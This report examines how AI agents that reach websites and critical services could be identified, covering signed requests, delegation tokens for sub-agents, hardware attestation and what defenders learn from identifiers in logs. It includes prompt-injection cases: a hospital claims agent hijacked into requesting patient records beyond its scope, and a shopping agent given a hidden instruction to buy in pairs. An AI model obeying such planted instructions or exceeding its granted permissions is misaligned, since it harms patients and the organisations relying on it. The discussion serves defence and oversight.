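An impostor can influence whether the server classes a request as invalid or unverified. Suppose an attacker names the hospital's address but signs with the attacker's own key. If the request gives the thumbprint of the hospital's key, the server finds that key, the signature check fails, and the request is invalid. If the request gives the thumbprint of the attacker's key, the server finds no such key in the directory, and the request is unverified, just as it would be if the hospital's website were down. The insurer should therefore record why a request was unverified, because a directory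 that responds but lacks the key is much more suspicious than one that does not respond.

Checking a signature takes a little time, mostly when the server has to fetch a directory. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* suggests that a site that needs to respond quickly can do so before checking the signature, then apply any penalty to the sender's later requests. A late check is good enough for the activity records that Mittelsteadt and colleagues want defenders to keep, but it would be a poor way to handle a bank transfer, which could go through before the signature was checked.

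### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Fetching the key shows only that the website at that address was serving it at the time. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether the request is allowed.

Anyone can register a domain with "tokenridge" in its name, publish a directory there and sign requests correctly, so the insurer has to confirm some other way, such as through a contract or a phone call, that agents.tokenridge.example belongs to the hospital. An attacker who signs with a key from their own domain will also pass the check. And a genuine hospital agent may ask for records it should not see.

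A signature also doesn't show that the sender is an AI agent. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers search crawlers, web archivers and link checkers as well as agents. An ordinary script can also sign requests. In Chan and colleagues' original definition, the first thing an agent identifier indicates is whether an AI agent is involved. A server that uses Web Bot Auth has to get this information from another source, such as what the operator has published about the address.

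A valid signature lets the server link a request to earlier ones from the same address. If the insurer has dealt with that address for six months, a new valid signature shows that the request comes from someone with access to the same operator's keys, so the insurer can compare today's behaviour with the past six months. This works only for operators who want to be recognised, because the draft does not try to stop anyone from abandoning an address with a bad record and setting up a new one.

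### Why the identifier is an address and not a key

An operator has to replace its keys from time to time, because a key is more likely to leak the longer it is in use. If servers recognised the hospital's agent by its key, the agent's record would start from nothing after each replacement. Web Bot Auth therefore uses the address of the keys as the identifier. The thumbprint wouldn't work, because it is computed from the key and changes with it.

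To rotate its keys, the hospital adds the new key to its directory before using it, and removes the old key only after it expires. During the overlap, servers accept signatures made with either key and log both under the same address. A server with a cached copy of the directory may keep accepting the old key until it refreshes that copy, and the draft has no faster way to revoke a stolen key.

A server also has to store each key with the address it came from. Suppose the insurer's server stores keys by thumbprint alone. An attacker publishes a key at their own address and sends an ordinary signed request, so the server fetches and caches the key. The attacker then sends a second request, signed with the same key, that names the hospital's address. The server finds the thumbprint in its cache, accepts the signature, and logs a visit from the hospital. The hospital can't detect or prevent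 this, because the server never contacts the hospital's directory. Meunier and Major therefore require servers to look up the address and the key as a pair.

An operator may use several addresses. Meunier and Major advise anyone who wants to tell two agents apart to give each its own key and directory. The hospital might use claims.tokenridge.example for one agent and booking.tokenridge.example for another. Mittelsteadt and colleagues object that Web Bot Auth does not distinguish between an organisation's agents. This is fair if the organisation signs everything from one address, which the draft permits, but the protocol also allows finer distinctions. In principle, each of a thousand copies could have its own address, but servers would then have to fetch a thousand directories.

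### A second signature from a remote browser

Some agents use a browser that a company such as Browserbase or Anchor Browser hosts in the cloud. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes this set-up for tasks like booking a flight. The request reaches the site from the browser company's machines, although another party's agent initiated it. Web Bot Auth lets both the browser company and the other party sign the request.

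In Meunier and Major's example, an agent requests a page for a user called Alice through a remote browser. The agent signs the method, the site, the path and the address of its own keys, and labels its entries `agent`. The remote browser then signs the same request under the label `browser`, and its signature also covers the agent's entries in all three headers.

The browser has to sign the agent's signature and every part of the request that the agent signed, because a signature value is only a string of characters and does not show what text produced it. For example, if the browser signed the agent's headers but not the path, somebody could copy all the headers onto a request for a different page, and the browser's signature would still pass. If the browser has changed something that the agent signed, it must not sign the agent's signature.

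The server checks the two signatures separately, so one can pass while the other fails. If both pass, they show that the browser company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that Alice's agent authorised the company to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other specifications. The agent's signature is still useful in an investigation. A hospital under attack could not tell the browser company's customers apart from that company's signature alone. If the request also carries the agent's signature, the hospital can call the browser company to end the session and the agent's operator to find out what went wrong.

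### A standard for websites

The working group is behind schedule. The IETF approved its charter on 23 October 2025 and set April 2026 as the date for sending the authentication standard to the body that gives final approval. Guidance for operators was due in August. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September.

Companies have started using the scheme while its specification is still changing. Cloudflare's original proposal, for example, put a bare domain name in the `Signature-Agent` header, but the current draft requires a labelled entry like the one in the hospital's request. Servers may, but need not, accept an older unlabelled form, so an agent that still sends it could fail at a site that accepts only the labelled form.

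The charter's scope is a bigger limitation for critical infrastructure. It covers websites that mainly serve people and excludes APIs, interfaces between agents, and every protocol other than HTTP. An insurer's web portal is in scope, but the API through which hospital software files claims and the specialised protocols that control pumps and power lines are not.

For APIs, this limit reflects what the group will standardise more than what the technique can do. HTTP Message Signatures can sign any web request, and Akamai, which delivers and filters traffic for websites, expects the same framework to extend to APIs. A regulator that wanted signed API requests today would still have to write some of the rules itself.

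### Which companies sign and check

Signature checking has spread mainly through companies that handle traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare proposed the scheme on 15 May 2025, according to Rijo's history of it. On 1 July Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its programme for verified bots, and on 28 August it added a category for agents that act for end users. Akamai had added support by November 2025, and its customers can allow, challenge, delay or block a visitor whose signature is valid. A bank that already uses either company can check signatures without building its own software.

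Cloudflare goes beyond the draft by requiring an operator to register its key directory before its traffic counts as verified, whereas Meunier and Major designed the protocol to need no prior contact. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* reported in November 2026 that Cloudflare's directory of known bots and agents had passed 800 entries and was growing by about 50 applications a week. Cloudflare also recognises bots by other means, so this figure is not a count of signers.

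*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents published in February, found only one that signed its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Six agents in the survey instead used User-Agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local IP addresses.

Amazon signs the browser traffic of Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which its customers run their own agents. According to Rijo, Amazon used one key for the whole service as of September 2026 and planned to introduce keys for individual customers. Until it does, a site can verify that a request came through Amazon's service but can't tell which customer sent it. Published lists of cloud IP addresses have much the same weakness.

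Google added an agent called Google-Agent to its documentation on 20 March 2026 and published instructions for checking its signatures on 4 May. Google is still experimenting with signing and signs only some of the agent's requests, under the address agent.bot.goog. It does not say what proportion. A missing signature therefore doesn't show that a visitor calling itself Google-Agent is fake, and Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and reverse DNS as well.

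Meta appears to have begun signing some requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. The evidence comes from Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed signatures on some requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, and from Meta-WebIndexer, one of its crawlers. Rijo reports that Segura saw the number of signed requests rising but still called it relatively small, and gave no count. Segura inferred from the traffic that Meta was running a test.

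In October 2025, Visa and Mastercard also worked with Cloudflare to build their schemes for purchases by agents on the same foundation, according to Rijo. So finance already has some experience with signed agent traffic, at least for purchases.

### How much agent traffic carries a signature

No company appears to have published the share of agent traffic that is signed, but DataDome's traffic counts allow a rough estimate. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome saw 58.2 million requests from browsers driven by AI agents in September 2026, up from 12.5 million in August. Muse accounted for 33% of September's total, although it became fully available only on 22 September. ChatGPT's cloud browser accounted for a larger share than Muse.

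If that browser is the ChatGPT Agent in the *Index* and still signs every request, more than a third of these requests carried a signature. The share for all agents is probably lower, because DataDome's total leaves out agents that pass for people.

The share of signed requests is much lower still when crawlers are counted. DataDome recorded nearly 25 billion requests in the third quarter from what it calls AI agents, a category that includes crawlers. Two Meta crawlers sent 49.7% of them. Meta seems to have started signing only in October, so at least about half of that traffic was unsigned.

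Muse and ChatGPT's browser together made at least about two thirds of the agent-driven browsing requests in DataDome's September data, so at least about that share would be signed if both signed every request. For consumer agents visiting websites, a few large companies could on their own reach the plurality that Mittelsteadt and colleagues think would be useful.

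## Showing whom an agent acts for, what it may do and what it runs

A valid signature shows an insurer which operator's key signed a request. That is most of what a site needs to know about a crawler such as GPTBot, which, as Cloudflare points out, does one repetitive job for the company that runs it. An agent that files claims or books flights works for someone other than its operator, and the operator's name does not show who asked for the work, what that person allowed, or which model and code are doing it.

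An operator can state in a token whom an agent acts for, what it may do and what it runs, but the receiving service can check the first two much better than the third. Login technology that many websites already use can carry proof of who authorised the agent and for what, provided both sides trust whoever issued the proof. Proof of what an agent is running exists mainly in research prototypes.

### Letting an agent act for a person

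When someone lets an online calendar read their flight bookings from an airline, the two services typically use a protocol called OAuth 2.0. The user approves the request on the airline's site, and the airline gives the calendar a token that works only for reading bookings. The calendar never receives the user's password. OpenID Connect adds login to OAuth. A service called an OpenID provider checks who the user is and signs an ID token, which other sites can verify.

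South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, extend both protocols to AI agents. They want a service to be able to verify that its visitor is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person permitted the action. The user logs in to an OpenID provider, registers the agent there, and issues it a new kind of token. A company that sells agents could handle the registration in the background whenever a customer creates one. The agent then has three tokens to show:

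- The user's ID token is the same one that an ordinary login produces.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities, its limits and its links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It refers to the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent.

The user signs the delegation token, so a bank could check that its customer granted the permission instead of relying on the agent vendor's word. Most people have never managed a signing key, so software on their phone or at their employer would probably sign for them, and the signature would then prove little more than that somebody pressed "approve".

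Describing an agent's limits also matters. In one of South and colleagues' examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's ordinary credentials. The portal provides a specialist's video assessment, which the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent bases its diagnosis on the written notes and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent had been identified to the portal as text-only, the portal could have asked for a human to review the video.

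Writing good permissions is harder than signing them. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report, from limits on resources, meaning the files, databases and web addresses an agent may use. They would build on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce a rule like "read-only access to this folder" even after someone has tricked the agent. Permissions in plain English are easier to write but too vague to rely on, since "sensitive data" can mean different things to the user and the model. As a compromise, a user might write that the agent can use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. A language model would turn this into a formal rule, which the user would check before it took effect. South and colleagues leave testing the accuracy of such translations to future work, and warn that people who get too many approval requests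 stop reading them.

Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the proof-of-personhood credential World ID, doubt that narrow permissions will be enough. According to Biometric Update, they argue that agents usually ask for broad permissions and get them, and that consumers may prefer an agent without limits to a restrictive one. This objection is good where consumers choose the agent, but weaker for a hospital, whose IT department sets the permissions and has its own reasons to keep them narrow.

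### Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions

South and colleagues describe a general design, while *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) specifies token fields and rules for checking them. OIDC-A is one author's proposal, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues count it among dozens of incompatible formats with no front-runner, but it shows clearly how a service could trace authority from a person to an agent and on to a sub-agent.

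Suppose Angela Smith, the staff member at Tokenridge General, lets Agent85CTQ submit claims and look up their status. Thirty seconds later the agent starts a helper, which only needs to look up one claim. Under OIDC-A, the identity provider could issue the helper this token:

```
{
  "iss": "https://idp.example",
  "sub": "Helper12",
  "aud": "https://claims.llmutual.example",
  "iat": 1796115630,
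  "exp": 1796119230,
  "agent_type": "domain_specific",
  "agent_model": "OpenModel-7B",
  "agent_provider": "tokenridge.example",
  "agent_instance_id": "Helper12",
  "delegator_sub": "Agent85CTQ",
  "delegation_purpose": "Look up claim 4471",
  "delegation_chain": [
    { "iss": "https://idp.example",
      "sub": "angela.smith",
      "aud": "Agent85CTQ",
      "delegated_at": 1796115600,
      "scope": "claims:submit claims:status" },
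    { "iss": "https://idp.example",
      "sub": "Agent85CTQ",
      "aud": "Helper12",
      "delegated_at": 1796115630,
      "scope": "claims:status" }
  ]
}
```

The first five fields come from OpenID Connect and give the token's issuer, subject, intended recipient, and times of issue and expiry. OIDC-A adds the rest, and requires the agent's type, model, provider and instance, as well as the identity of whoever most recently delegated authority to it. It recommends including the agent's purpose and makes the delegation chain optional.

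Each entry in the chain records one grant of authority. Here `sub` is the party giving permission, `aud` is the party receiving it, and `scope` lists what the permission covers. The insurer has to make seven checks:

1. The grants are in chronological order.
2. The insurer trusts the issuer of every grant.
3. The recipient of each grant is the giver of the next. Agent85CTQ fills both roles here.
4. No grant exceeds what its giver held.
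5. Any constraints, such as a time limit, still hold.
6. If the individual grants carry signatures, those signatures are valid.
7. The chain satisfies the insurer's own policy, for instance on its maximum length.

If the helper's grant also listed `records:read`, the fourth check would fail, because Agent85CTQ could not pass on a permission Smith never gave it.

The fourth check is harder than it looks. In Nagabhushanaradhya's example, a user grants an agent the scope "email calendar", and the agent passes "calendar:view" to a sub-agent. A person can see that viewing a calendar is part of using it, but a program can't tell this from the strings alone, and OAuth leaves their meaning to each server. An insurer that received tokens from hundreds of hospitals would need a shared list showing which permissions include others.

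The sixth check applies only if someone has signed the individual grants, which OIDC-A does not require. Without those signatures, the insurer relies on the identity provider's signature over the whole token. A careless or compromised provider could write any chain, including one that began with an employee who had approved nothing. South and colleagues' user-signed delegation token would give the insurer separate evidence for at least the first grant.

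Under OIDC-A, an agent instance typically belongs to one task or conversation, so Agent85CTQ builds up a lasting record only if the provider puts the same identifier in each new token. The tokens should be short-lived. Nagabhushanaradhya's sample token expires after 24 hours, and the one above after an hour.

### The claims agent at the insurer

Mittelsteadt and colleagues use OIDC-A for their hospital example, in which Agent85CTQ works alone and may only submit claims. The agent presents its token to LLMutual's claims API, and the insurer's server checks the signature and the registry entry before letting the agent proceed.

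While submitting a claim, the agent also starts requesting the patient's past insurance records. The insurer's security team notices that the requests fall outside the agent's declared scope and blocks it. The team warns the healthcare sector's information sharing and analysis centre that any agent using the identifier Agent85CTQ may be compromised. Hospitals and insurers use the centre to exchange warnings of attacks. The token names Tokenridge General as the authorising organisation, so the team also knows whom to call. The hospital searches its logs, finds that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent, and shuts it down.

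A well-built claims API would refuse the request for records even without a token, because an account for submitting claims should not be able to read records. The declared scope also lets the insurer see that a registered claims agent is doing something its owner said it would not do, whereas the same request from an unknown program may only mean that the program is badly configured. The insurer can then respond faster, because the identifier shows who runs the agent.

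The hijacking was detected only because the attacker wanted something outside the scope. If the malicious prompt had told the agent to submit inflated claims, every request would have matched the token. OIDC-A has a field for constraints, where the hospital could set a maximum amount per claim or restrict the agent to a list of patients. Such limits would catch more misuse, but someone at the hospital has to write them and keep them up to date.

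The registry check matters because a token's contents do not reflect changes made after it is issued. In Mittelsteadt and colleagues' example, the token includes a status field, which OIDC-A does not define. The field would still read "active" an hour after the hospital had revoked the identifier. OIDC-A instead lets a service ask the issuer whether a token is still valid, and the insurer would need to do this often enough to detect a revocation promptly.

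South and colleagues also give an example in which a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent process a claim together. They worry about an impostor that poses as the hospital and submits fraudulent claims. A fake insurer would be just as serious, because the hospital's agent would send it patients' medical details. The insurer therefore has to identify itself as well.

### Agents inside one organisation

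All of this is easier when one organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Organisations use Microsoft Entra to manage logins, and Entra Agent ID extends it to AI agents. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the platform gives each agent an identifier, authenticates it, and manages its credentials from issue to revocation. Administrators can watch for failed access attempts, sudden rises in sign-ins, and use of unfamiliar resources. They can also mark an agent as "confirmed compromised".

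If a hospital administrator marks Agent85CTQ as compromised, the hospital's internal systems can block it quickly because they check the platform that records this before they admit an agent. The insurer's systems don't check that platform, so LLMutual can go on accepting the agent's token until the token expires, the insurer checks its status with the issuer, or someone at the hospital calls the insurer.

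The evidence is also split between the hospital and the insurer. The hospital can see when and from where its agent signed in, but only the insurer can see that the agent asked for the wrong records, so an administrator at the hospital might see nothing unusual.

Two organisations can agree to trust each other's directories. This is practical for a hospital and its main insurer, but an insurer that deals with a thousand hospitals would have to maintain a thousand agreements, and some of those hospitals will use products with different identifier formats. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore regard authentication as partly solved in closed systems but much weaker between organisations.

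### Many users behind one agent

A hospital that runs its own claims agent is both the agent's operator and its principal. With consumer agents, one operator may serve millions of unconnected people. Cloudflare's position paper *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026), by product director Bryan Becker, discusses consumer agents and gives Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots as examples.

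The paper compares an agent to Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If a client disputes a purchase, the shop can't prove which of the four authorised it, because it dealt only with Ezra. If a bank notices that one client is using Ezra to guess passwords, it can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The rule Cloudflare draws from such cases, the "Intermediation Principle", is that users and sites should keep their business relationship and their security responsibilities even when an agent stands between them (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*).

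Cloudflare proposes four levels of user identity, and a site would choose among them according to the risk.

| Level | What the site learns about the user | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No identifier | Judge the agent as a whole |
| Session | Which requests belong to one session with one agent instance | Stop that session |
| Account | A stable identifier from the operator or a third party | Link the user's visits over time |
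| Unique | A third party's identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or World ID | Recognise the user across operators |

A patient portal might let an agent look up opening hours without identifying itself but require an account identifier to book an appointment. With session-level identifiers, Ezra's bank could interrupt the password guessing, but the client could start a new session a minute later. Account-level identifiers would let the bank link the two sessions.

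Session identifiers would also be useful where many customers share one signing key, as on Amazon's AgentCore, because a hospital could stop one customer's session without blocking the others. But the hospital has to trust the operator to identify which requests belong together. A dishonest operator could give an abusive user a new account identifier for every visit.

Cloudflare's remedy is to hold operators responsible for their users' behaviour. Sites would report abusive users to the operator, which would have to act on the reports, much as email providers act on spam reports. Cloudflare plans to ask operators for evidence of such controls before it grants them verified status, but has given no date for the change. Whether this works will depend on how closely Cloudflare checks the evidence.

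Cloudflare's Account Abuse Protection, available in early access, flags logins and sign-ups that come from personal agents. It also lets a site apply a firewall rule to a "hashed user ID", a fixed string that stands for one account, so the site can restrict that account without blocking other users of the same agent. This would work well against an account that places fraudulent orders, but it looks less useful against password guessing. If the hash stands for the account under attack, a guesser who tries a hundred accounts will appear under a hundred hashes, all belonging to the intended victims. To stop the guesser, the site would still need a session or account identifier from the agent's operator.

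Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity have also started a coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, to examine existing protocols and bring well-defined problems to the IETF. They have invited agent developers, payment companies and firms that verify customers' identities. Rijo reported on 8 November that the coalition had not named its members. Both founders have products to sell in this area. Cloudflare sells the controls, and Tools for Humanity's World ID is one of the credentials that would satisfy the highest level. Tools for Humanity says World ID has more than 40 million users.

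Banks seem to want something like this. Biometric Update cites a survey by Signicat, another identity company, in which 95% of financial providers planned to support applications started by a customer's authorised agent. The same providers were already worried about confirming that the customer had authorised the application.

Cloudflare is also working on anonymous alternatives. It earlier suggested anonymous credentials as a way to manage an agent platform's users individually, because blocking the whole platform would also block honest users. In a separate project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify, it is developing Private Access Control Tokens. A site that has good reason to think a visitor is human would issue these tokens, and the visitor's browser could present them to other sites. The tokens show that a human is involved without identifying that person. A bank could use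 them to reduce automated abuse, but not to find out which customer an agent is acting for.

Most of the position paper concerns agents that run on an operator's remote machines. If an agent such as OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, there may be no operator to supply a session or account identifier.

### Proving what an agent is running

The token for Agent85CTQ lists its model as OpenModel-7B, but neither the signature nor the registry shows that this is true.

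Attestation can supply better evidence. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into a processor. When the processor starts a protected virtual machine, it computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads and signs a report containing it. Anyone checking the machine verifies the signature using the manufacturer's public key and compares the measurement with that of software they already know. They also send a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

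Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI agents in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*. Their system, Omega, uses AMD processors and Nvidia H100 graphics chips that encrypt the data they are processing, so even the cloud company that owns the machines can't read it. The processor measures a small monitoring program, which then checks the layers of software above it as they load. The graphics chip has its own attestation. After each task, Omega issues a report with measurements of the agent's code, the model, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that customise the model), the rules in force, the input and the result. If somebody had replaced OpenModel-7B, the model's measurement would no longer match.

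Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for verifying security protocols, to prove that any report that passes the check must come from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that the hardware's own attestation works, and it covers only the protocol, not the finished software. The prototype they tested did not yet include the hardware barriers meant to separate agents from the monitoring layers. The design does not address physical attacks or side channels, which leak secrets through things like timing.

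*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of protected hardware for AI agents, ranks Omega's treatment of identity among the more complete in current research. It also describes BlockA2A, which combines hardware attestation to show which code is running with a shared ledger that records what the agents did. Little of this is in use. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say that attestation by a provider is technically feasible in a controlled cloud but neither widespread nor standardised.

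### Why agents are harder to attest than fixed software

A program that controls a pump may run unchanged for years. An engineer can test it, record its measurement and later confirm that the same program is still in place. It will behave much as it did in the tests, so a matching measurement is a good guide to what it will do.

The measurement of an AI agent is a much poorer guide to its behaviour. The same code and model will submit a claim after reading one document and ask for a patient's records after reading another. The malicious prompt that hijacked Agent85CTQ changed neither the program nor the weights, so an attestation report on both would have looked normal. Omega also measures the input, which would help an investigator afterwards, but a hash does not show whether the document contains an attack.

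An agent also depends on things that run elsewhere, such as websites, pricing services and other companies' agents. Omega treats outside tools, models and agents as untrusted until it has measured and authenticated them. After that, it assumes they will behave as measured and does not defend against a later compromise. This is a big assumption for an online service that its owner updates every week, and an ordinary website has nothing for Omega to measure.

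Attestation delays add up when agents start other agents. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, while a task's input and output added about 0.2 seconds. Starting a separate protected virtual machine took another 18 seconds. These delays matter little for an agent that runs for months, but if a claims agent started a helper for each of 200 patients, each in its own virtual machine, they would total nearly two and a half hours. Omega places many agents in one protected machine and reuses the measurements of parts that have not changed. On the same figures, this would cut the total to a little over six minutes.

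Omega deals with unpredictable behaviour by putting a separate program between the agent and the outside world. The program checks every attempt to use a tool or contact another agent against written rules that the agent cannot change. In one test case, a shopping agent receives a hidden instruction to always buy guitars in pairs. A rule that allows only one purchase blocks the second guitar, even if the agent follows the hidden instruction.

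This could be more valuable to an insurer than a report on the model. Suppose the hospital ran Agent85CTQ on such a system, with a rule that the agent may only submit claims to LLMutual. A report that included the measurement of this rule would show the insurer that the request for records could not leave the hospital's system, even if someone hijacked the agent. The declared scope in an OIDC-A token gives no such assurance. However, the rule would not block inflated claims, because it could not distinguish them from honest ones.

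Bodea and colleagues designed Omega for a different use. Its reports go to the user who submitted the task and protect that user against a dishonest cloud company. The insurer, which wants protection against the agent and perhaps its operator, would also need the reports and a list of known-good measurements to compare them with. OIDC-A has a field for attestation evidence and requires the same comparison. Somebody would have to update the list with every release, because a new version of the agent's code or model has a new measurement. An attacker could also truthfully attest a malicious agent, and the insurer would learn only that it did not recognise the software.

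Attesting the model also requires access to the machine that runs it. Omega's tests used an open Llama model on the researchers' own server. Many agents instead call a closed model through its developer's API. The hospital cannot measure a model on someone else's computers, so the developer would have to supply the evidence.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues conclude that early standards should require proof only of who issued an identifier, who operates the agent, and whether the credential is still valid. Requirements for delegation and behaviour could follow as the technology improves. Until then, an insurer can use the model name in a token to look up known weaknesses or to ask the hospital a question, but should not treat the name as grounds for admitting an agent.

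## What identifiers would tell a defender

The proposal to require agent identifiers in critical infrastructure rests mainly on what security teams could learn from them. The argument of Mittelsteadt and colleagues comes down to five premises:

1. Enough of the agents that reach critical infrastructure will carry identifiers.
2. An identifier will point to the right party and be hard to forge.
3. Identified traffic tells defenders something they would not otherwise know.
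4. A missing identifier is informative.
5. The gain outweighs the privacy cost and the legitimate traffic that services will refuse.

The records are usable only if premises 1 and 2 hold. Premises 3 and 4 describe separate benefits, so the proposal could still be justified if one of them were false. But if premise 3 were false, identifiers would only sort visitors into those that have one and those that don't. Premise 3 is hard to judge in the abstract because defenders already know a good deal about their traffic, and an identifier is useful only for what it adds to that knowledge.

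### What the logs already show

Many hospital and bank services require a login. Chan and colleagues note that on such services, an agent's actions are by default attributable to the user whose account it is using. The log does not show whether the user or the agent acted. Zohaib Ahmed, chief executive of Resemble AI, describes the same problem inside companies in Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (2026). Employees' agents run on the employees' own credentials, so in most logs an agent looks like a very busy person. An analyst may suspect an agent when an account reads 400 emails in two minutes at 3am. An agent that works at a human pace during office hours is harder to identify.

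An identifier would settle that question, name the operator, and connect one agent's visits even if it used several accounts. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (2026) describes a case where one could have saved work. In September 2026, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on the sites of a large telecom carrier. Within three weeks it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The visitor logged in, passed multi-factor authentication, looked at bills and picked out devices to buy. Its requests were labelled as coming from a normal desktop browser.

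Analysts could tell this traffic apart from that of the carrier's customers when a new version of the browser came out. The customers took about two weeks to switch, but nearly all of this traffic was using the new version within about 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated a whole fleet of cloud browsers. A signature would have shown the common operator from the first request.

The traffic turned out to be harmless, and the carrier let it continue under monitoring. An identifier would therefore only have saved analysts some investigative work, but that still helps an overloaded security team. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which security operations centres received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and left 67% of them unreviewed.

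### Counting agent traffic

The first of the four uses that Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe is counting log entries. Each entry needs the time, the agent's identifier, the operator, the page or function the agent requested, and the result of the signature check. Software totals the entries by agent and by operator and compares each day's totals with those of an ordinary day.

Counting agent visits by name alone can greatly overstate them. Help Net Security reports that in one week of October 2026, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits from attackers who were testing stolen passwords under the name of a widely used consumer agent. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that Cequence, the source of the figures, counted across five industries that week. If the real agent signed all its requests, the marketplace could exclude unsigned visits under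 that name from its count.

It did not need signatures to notice the attack, however, because all 414,210 visits went to the sign-in page and returned an error, a pattern no customer's agent would produce. Cequence advises its customers to judge a session by its behaviour, regardless of its declared identity. At another company, behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence sells behavioural analysis, so it has an interest in giving this advice, but the marketplace case supports it.

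Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest watching the ratio of identified to unidentified traffic, since a sudden change could mean an attack at machine scale. A product launch could also change the ratio, so a defender who watched it alone might have had a false alarm in September 2026, when Meta's Muse became fully available. If each entry included the operator's name, the defender could see how much of the rise came from one new agent.

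### Spotting unusual behaviour by one agent

The second use is comparing an agent with its own past, which can be much more sensitive than watching total traffic. In an invented example, an insurer receives about 200,000 agent requests on a normal day, and the total typically varies by about 10,000. One clinic's claims agent makes about 300 of these requests, give or take 30. If an attacker hijacks that agent and it makes 3,000 requests in a day, the extra 2,700 are within the total's normal variation but are about 90 times the agent's own.

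People often measure how unusual a count is by subtracting the average and dividing by the typical variation. For the insurer's total, the extra 2,700 requests give 2,700 / 10,000 = 0.27, which is well within normal variation. For the clinic's agent, they give 2,700 / 30 = 90, which should trigger any alarm. To calculate the second figure, the insurer needs a log that records the agent's identifier with each request and enough history to know what is normal for that agent.

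If the clinic's agent has its own account or API key at the insurer, the insurer can already do the same calculation. The identifier helps when several agents share one key, as many do, or when an agent visits without an account. It would also let the insurer recognise an agent that changes accounts.

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (2026) describes a real comparison of this type. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, studied visitors that used the names of AI companies' crawlers in July and August 2026. Anthropic's real crawler requested robots.txt, the file that sets a site's rules for crawlers, more than any other path, and did not request credential files. The impostors never requested robots.txt and searched for passwords and private keys. GreyNoise could separate the two groups because Anthropic publishes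 its crawler's IP addresses. A defender must be able to verify a crawler's name to make this comparison, and an IP list is enough for that if the crawler uses fixed addresses.

Crawlers and claims agents have narrow jobs, so their normal behaviour is easy to describe. General consumer agents do a wider range of tasks. In Cequence's sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products, while about one in seven involved booking, buying, signing in or managing an account. An agent that does all of these for millions of people has no useful normal pattern unless the identifier also separates its users or sessions.

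A new agent also has no history for a defender to check. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect sophisticated attackers to change identities often, as they already change IP addresses, so that defenders never accumulate much history on them.

### Reconstructing an incident

After an attack, investigators want to know what the intruder touched and in what order. If every log entry carries the identifiers of the agent and its parent, an investigator can search for the agent's identifier and sort the results by time to list the records it opened. The investigator can also use the parent identifiers to find any helper agents. The agent's operator, given the identifier, can look up the instructions behind each request and compare its own records with the target's.

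Without identifiers, investigators have to link log entries by account, address and timing, so an agent that uses twenty stolen accounts looks at first like twenty users. An identifier would link those accounts to one agent, provided that the agent kept presenting it while using them. An attacker is unlikely to allow that, but it is quite possible for an agent that someone has hijacked without altering its software.

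Mittelsteadt and colleagues also suggest investigating whether identifiers could help with provenance-based intrusion detection. This method records how processes, files and network connections affect one another, builds a graph of normal activity, and looks for chains of events that do not fit it. With identifiers, an agent could appear in the graph as a separate object.

### Linking incidents across organisations

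The fourth use depends on two organisations finding the same identifier in their logs. A hospital and a bank that each saw a few odd requests might learn that one agent, or two agents with the same parent, made all of them. Both need to have kept the identifiers in a format the other can read, and they need somewhere to compare them, such as an information-sharing body.

Analysts can already link attacks without agent identifiers. GreyNoise found that six of the false crawler names shared one client fingerprint and the same 824 IP addresses. The fingerprint had appeared with more than 1,500 different User-Agent strings over the previous 90 days. The addresses were spread over 795 separate address blocks, so a site could not have stopped the visitors by blocking a few networks. Analysts could make these links even though the attacker was lying about who they were. A matching identifier would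 be quicker to find and harder to dispute than a matching fingerprint, but this attacker probably would not have supplied one.

Linking also needs more participants than the other uses. Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even if few others adopt it. A single insurer can learn what is normal for the agents that visit it, but it can't link its incidents to anyone else's until others keep the same records.

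### An unmeasured gain

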